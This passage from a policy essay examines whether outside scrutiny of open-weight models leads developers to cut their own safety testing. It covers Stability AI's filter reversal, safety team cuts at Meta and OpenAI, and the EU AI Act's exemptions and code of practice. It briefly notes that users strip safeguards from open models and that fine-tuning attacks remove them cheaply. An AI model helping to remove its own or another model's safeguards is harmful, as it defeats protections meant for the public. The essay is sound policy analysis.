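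Moonshot therefore appealed to outsiders' work on other software while taking on a task that only the developer can do. The American and British institutes' July tests of Kimi K3 may have influenced its decision, but Chinese regulation is at least as plausible a cause. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities.

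### Stability AI's reversal

Stability AI helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion and released it openly in August 2022. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The New York Times that autumn, "We trust people, and we trust the community." The software included a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing the code.

Stability then took more responsibility itself. It filtered most sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released that November. Many users complained, partly because the filter had also removed a lot of ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1 with a less strict filter.

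In this case, a developer increased its safety work and then partly reversed itself. Outsiders influenced the decision as dissatisfied customers, not by doing the safety work in the developer's place. Some kept using version 1.5. Transformer reports that people discovered after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The publisher eventually withdrew version 1.5, but copies remained in circulation.

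A developer gains less from making a safer version when users keep the old one, much as it does when people make copies with the safeguards removed. Stability's experience suggests that pressure from users may threaten developers' safety work more than help from volunteers does, at least when a safeguard also makes the product worse.

### Why companies cut safety staff

No public document shows that any of these developers cut safety staff or testing because outsiders were doing the work. The reasons they gave, and the pattern of the cuts, fit other explanations better.

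Cost explains some of Meta's staff cuts in 2023, when the company was laying off people in almost every department. If Meta had made the cuts because outsiders were helping with safety, it should have cut safety staff more heavily than recruitment or marketing staff. Most of the Responsible AI team stayed at Meta and moved to other groups in a reorganisation.

Meta made the 2025 changes mainly to move faster. Automated risk assessments let product teams release features sooner, and Wang wanted quicker decisions in the AI division. Volunteer researchers outside Meta could not have replaced the risk reviewers, even with a copy of Llama, because the reviewers examined changes to Meta's apps before the public saw them.

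The cuts at FAIR fit better with the idea that outside work replaces a developer's own. FAIR did a lot of general research, and a company can get that from universities more easily than it can get outside tests of its unreleased models. But much of FAIR's work had nothing to do with safety, and Meta had other reasons to reorganise. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users in April 2025, and it had since spent heavily to recruit researchers for a new group that the October cuts spared.

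Closed developers have lost safety staff too. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in 2023 while hurrying to add OpenAI's models to its products. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control highly capable AI, but dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded a group that advised on readiness for more powerful AI.

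Testing time has shrunk at closed companies too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Meta gave a similar explanation for changes to its risk reviews.

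None of these companies had publicly released the weights of the models concerned, so they could not have been relying on the scrutiny that open weights allow. Competition and a desire for speed are evidently enough to make a developer reduce its safety work. These pressures could also make it hard to detect a smaller effect of outside help at open developers. A manager under pressure to release a model might be more willing to shorten the tests if thousands of people are about to examine it anyway, and would have little reason to record that.

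Whistleblowers have described why safety lost influence at OpenAI, so internal reasons sometimes become public. If employees at Meta or Mistral had heard managers use the open-source community as an excuse for safety cuts, some might have mentioned it after leaving. The absence of such accounts is slight evidence against large, deliberate cuts of this kind. It is weaker evidence about whether companies planned fewer tests or hired fewer safety staff because they expected the community to do the work.

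## What the law asks of developers that release weights

The European Union has excused developers that publish their weights only from some paperwork, and the exemption doesn't cover the most advanced models. Lawmakers could go further and excuse these developers from testing if they believed that outside scrutiny could replace a developer's own safety work. US federal officials have praised outside scrutiny but let developers decide whether to publish.

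### What the EU's exemption covers

The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once a company makes it available in the EU, even as a free download. The Act calls that company the provider. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider has four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it tested the model and what it found.
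2. Give businesses that build on the model documentation about its abilities and limitations.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

A provider is exempt from the first two obligations if it uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider must not charge for the model, and that a provider outside the EU that meets these conditions need not appoint a representative there. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence would meet the licensing condition, but a licence that barred some companies from using the model probably would not.

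None of the four duties requires a provider to test for safety, so the exemption doesn't let openness replace testing. But it does remove a useful record of the developer's testing before release. Outsiders can use the weights to measure how a model behaves, but not to find out which tests the developer ran. Without the documentation, the authorities may not know either, which makes it harder to notice when a developer cuts back on testing.

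The exemption from the second duty affects application makers, whom Arthur Mensch wants to be responsible for safety. They already complain about poor documentation, and the provider of an exempt model has to give them only the published information about the model's use.

In the debate over these exemptions, some lawmakers feared that regulating open models would stifle innovation and knowledge sharing, while others worried about the security risks of unrestricted release, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024). Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* attributes the exemptions to open source's value for research, innovation and economic growth. Neither account mentions a belief that the community would do the developers' safety testing.

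*Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, explains why the other two duties remain. Publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data its developer used or how the developer respected copyright. Lawmakers therefore accepted openness in place of disclosure only where publishing the model reveals the relevant information.

### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not apply to a model that presents "systemic risk", which broadly means that it matches the most capable models and could do widespread harm. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but according to Recital 104, an open licence is not "a sufficient reason" to exempt a model from the duties.

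Those duties include testing. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold, which is normally before release, so volunteers who start work when the weights appear would be too late to fulfil them.

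The threshold is a rough measure of danger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Muse Glimmer, would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 calculations. Many models that run on a home computer probably fall below the threshold, even though users can easily remove their safeguards. The Commission must adjust the figure as technology changes. Until it does, or designates a particular model, these rules don't require developers of smaller open models to test them for dangerous abilities.

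### When someone who modifies a model takes on duties

Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The Commission describes this as an indicative test, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

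Hardly anyone who removes safeguards will come near the one-third limit. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and could have used 600 times more before reaching it. People who produce models with the safeguards removed therefore do not take on a provider's duties, and neither do businesses that fine-tune a model to make it safer.

The EU has put the main testing duties on developers of the most advanced models, and started enforcing them first. This has one advantage over Mensch's division of labour, because in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, a weak requirement only on those who adapt a model lets its developer cut its own effort. Businesses that build high-risk applications, such as hiring tools, will have their own duties, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some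 of these until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. About 26 companies, including Mistral, were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused, claiming that the code restricts innovation. The official list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also omits DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

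Companies that don't sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission how they do so. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) names Meta's Llama among the models advanced enough for the code's safety chapter to cover. Mistral signed the code, but the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so Mistral isn't committed to the same tests for every model.

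The safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office on each model it covers. They must assess four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. With some exceptions, they must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to testing it themselves.

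Some of this is harder for developers that release weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code acknowledges how difficult it is to monitor misuse once people have downloaded a model. The code therefore encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the businesses that use their models.

### Enforcement so far

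Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For open weights, the power to fine is probably the strongest of the three, because restricting access doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office has limited capacity to check providers' work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on others' models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI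 Office's first requests for information*. These channels could help reveal whether companies are relying on outsiders, since an employee could report, for example, that a manager cancelled a test because "the community will find it".

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies mainly sell closed models, so the episode is weak evidence of how strictly the Commission will treat open-weight developers.

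### The American approach

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, accepted much of the developers' argument in *Public Safety*, the safety chapter of its 2024 report on open weights. It wrote that open weights let more people look for vulnerabilities and adapt safeguards to particular uses. A company building a therapy chatbot, for instance, could filter out harmful mental-health advice that a general developer might not anticipate.

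NTIA also thought that outside auditors could check developers' internal tests, and that developers could use the findings to improve their next models. Both benefits depend on developers continuing their own safety work. The agency cautioned that weights alone are not enough for the most thorough testing.

NTIA found inadequate evidence of marginal risk for both weapons and cyberattacks. Marginal risk is the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. At the time, NTIA judged that no model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It also found little evidence about which safeguards would work on published weights. Its report recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet.

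This argument was reasonable in 2024, but NTIA held claims about risks to a stricter standard than claims about benefits. It asked how much danger open weights added, yet accepted that community safety work "could result in safer models" without measuring how often it did. The chapter also did not examine whether developers would do less safety work of their own because of the community's. It came closest when it warned that open weights might let some developers ignore good safety practice and start a "race to the bottom". The evidence on risk has also changed, because an open model has now completed several multi-stage cyberattacks in tests.

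Federal policy has since become more favourable to open release. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI safety in January 2025, including its reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. That July, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed open weights. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to publish weights.

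State laws have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on large developers. Neither law exempts a developer for publishing its weights. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

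The revenue limits exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, whether their models are open or closed. EleutherAI would be exempt because it is small, while Meta would still have those duties even if it released a model openly. If lawmakers want to avoid burdening volunteers, revenue limits do this more precisely than exempting all open models.

### Making openness depend on demonstrated safety

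In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers earn the right to release a model openly. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and develop tests for specific threats. Developers could publish most models freely, but would need stronger evidence of safety for more capable ones. If a developer couldn't make a useful but dangerous model safe enough, it might let approved researchers download it, much as medical databases give vetted scientists access to patients' data. Others could experiment with the model through a protected service without receiving the weights. Some models might stay closed to almost everyone.

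The centre mainly argues that companies currently set their own standards, so one can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. It compared Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged for possible weapons risks, with an open DeepSeek model that outscored it on general benchmarks in mid-2025. The comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was more dangerous, since a high general score may come mostly from mathematics and programming. DeepSeek has since adopted its own tiers, but it decides for itself whether a model qualifies for release.

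Critics can object that fixed duties hurt the developers with the fewest resources. If the required tests cost $1 million, that would be trivial for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but half the budget of a non-profit that spends $2 million. The non-profit may also depend on shared tests and tools, so a rule that ignored outside work would make it pay to repeat work that others had already done. If it stopped training models, researchers could lose openly documented models like Pythia.

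The proposal partly meets this objection. The Centre for Future Generations' later *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* calls for minimal restrictions on lower-risk models, but a small developer would still have to show that its model belonged in that category. A government institute could provide a cheap standard test and accept results from other developers' models where they clearly applied. This would deliberately substitute public work for the developer's own safety work, and would probably be a good use of public money if it let a non-profit spend more on research.

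Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access is expensive to run, and say that developers committed to openness should help pay for it. Restrictions would also reduce the number of outside testers just as a model became more dangerous. That loss may be worth accepting for biological weapons, where a few specialists can do the most important tests, but it would be harder to justify for problems such as poor refusals in less common languages.

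### What a legal minimum does

A legal minimum limits how far a developer can cut back but gives it no reason to do more than the minimum. In the first economic example, a developer wanted 10 units of safety in total and supplied 6 when outsiders supplied 4. A legal minimum of 5 would not change that. If outsiders increase their work to 8, the developer would like to cut its own to 2 but can legally cut only from 6 to 5, so total safety rises from 10 to 13.

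Laws don't specify exactly how much developers must spend on safety. The EU requires particular kinds of work, and a developer could do all of them cheaply and badly. Its requirement for state-of-the-art testing may help, because the standard rises as methods improve. If university researchers publish a better way to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, a developer may eventually have to use it. The research would then add to the developer's work, even if the developer would have preferred to rely on it instead of doing its own.

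Governments can use purchasing to encourage safety work beyond what the law requires. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that public bodies favour products with demonstrated safety evaluations over equally capable ones without them. EU governments and agencies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so even a small share of that spending could make testing profitable. But buyers would need to judge the quality of the tests, or developers might compete by publishing longer reports.

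### Testing since the duties began

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of new models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Large 2. No public evidence shows that the Act has changed how much any open-weight developer tests, but there has been little time to see an effect.

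Meta now publishes more testing in some respects. It released Llama 4 openly in April 2025, and Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the model against Meta's own safety framework. In August 2026, Meta published some test scores for Muse Glimmer. The Act may have contributed, but so may Meta's reorganisation of its AI work.

Mistral is the more useful developer to watch because it signed the code and had published little about safety beyond a moderation framework by mid-2025. It still doesn't seem to have published detailed tests of dangerous abilities. DeepSeek and Z.ai have disclosed more about safety without signing the code, but Chinese regulation or the American government's tests could explain that as easily as European law could.

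A company could also test much more without its published results showing it, because the technical documentation that the Act requires goes to the authorities on request, and signatories send their safety reports to the AI Office. If the AI Office released even summary figures, researchers could compare each developer's tests of models just above the 10^25 threshold with its tests of models just below. Much lighter testing below the threshold would suggest that the developer was doing the extra testing because of the law, but it wouldn't show whether the developer tested less below the threshold because it was relying on outsiders.
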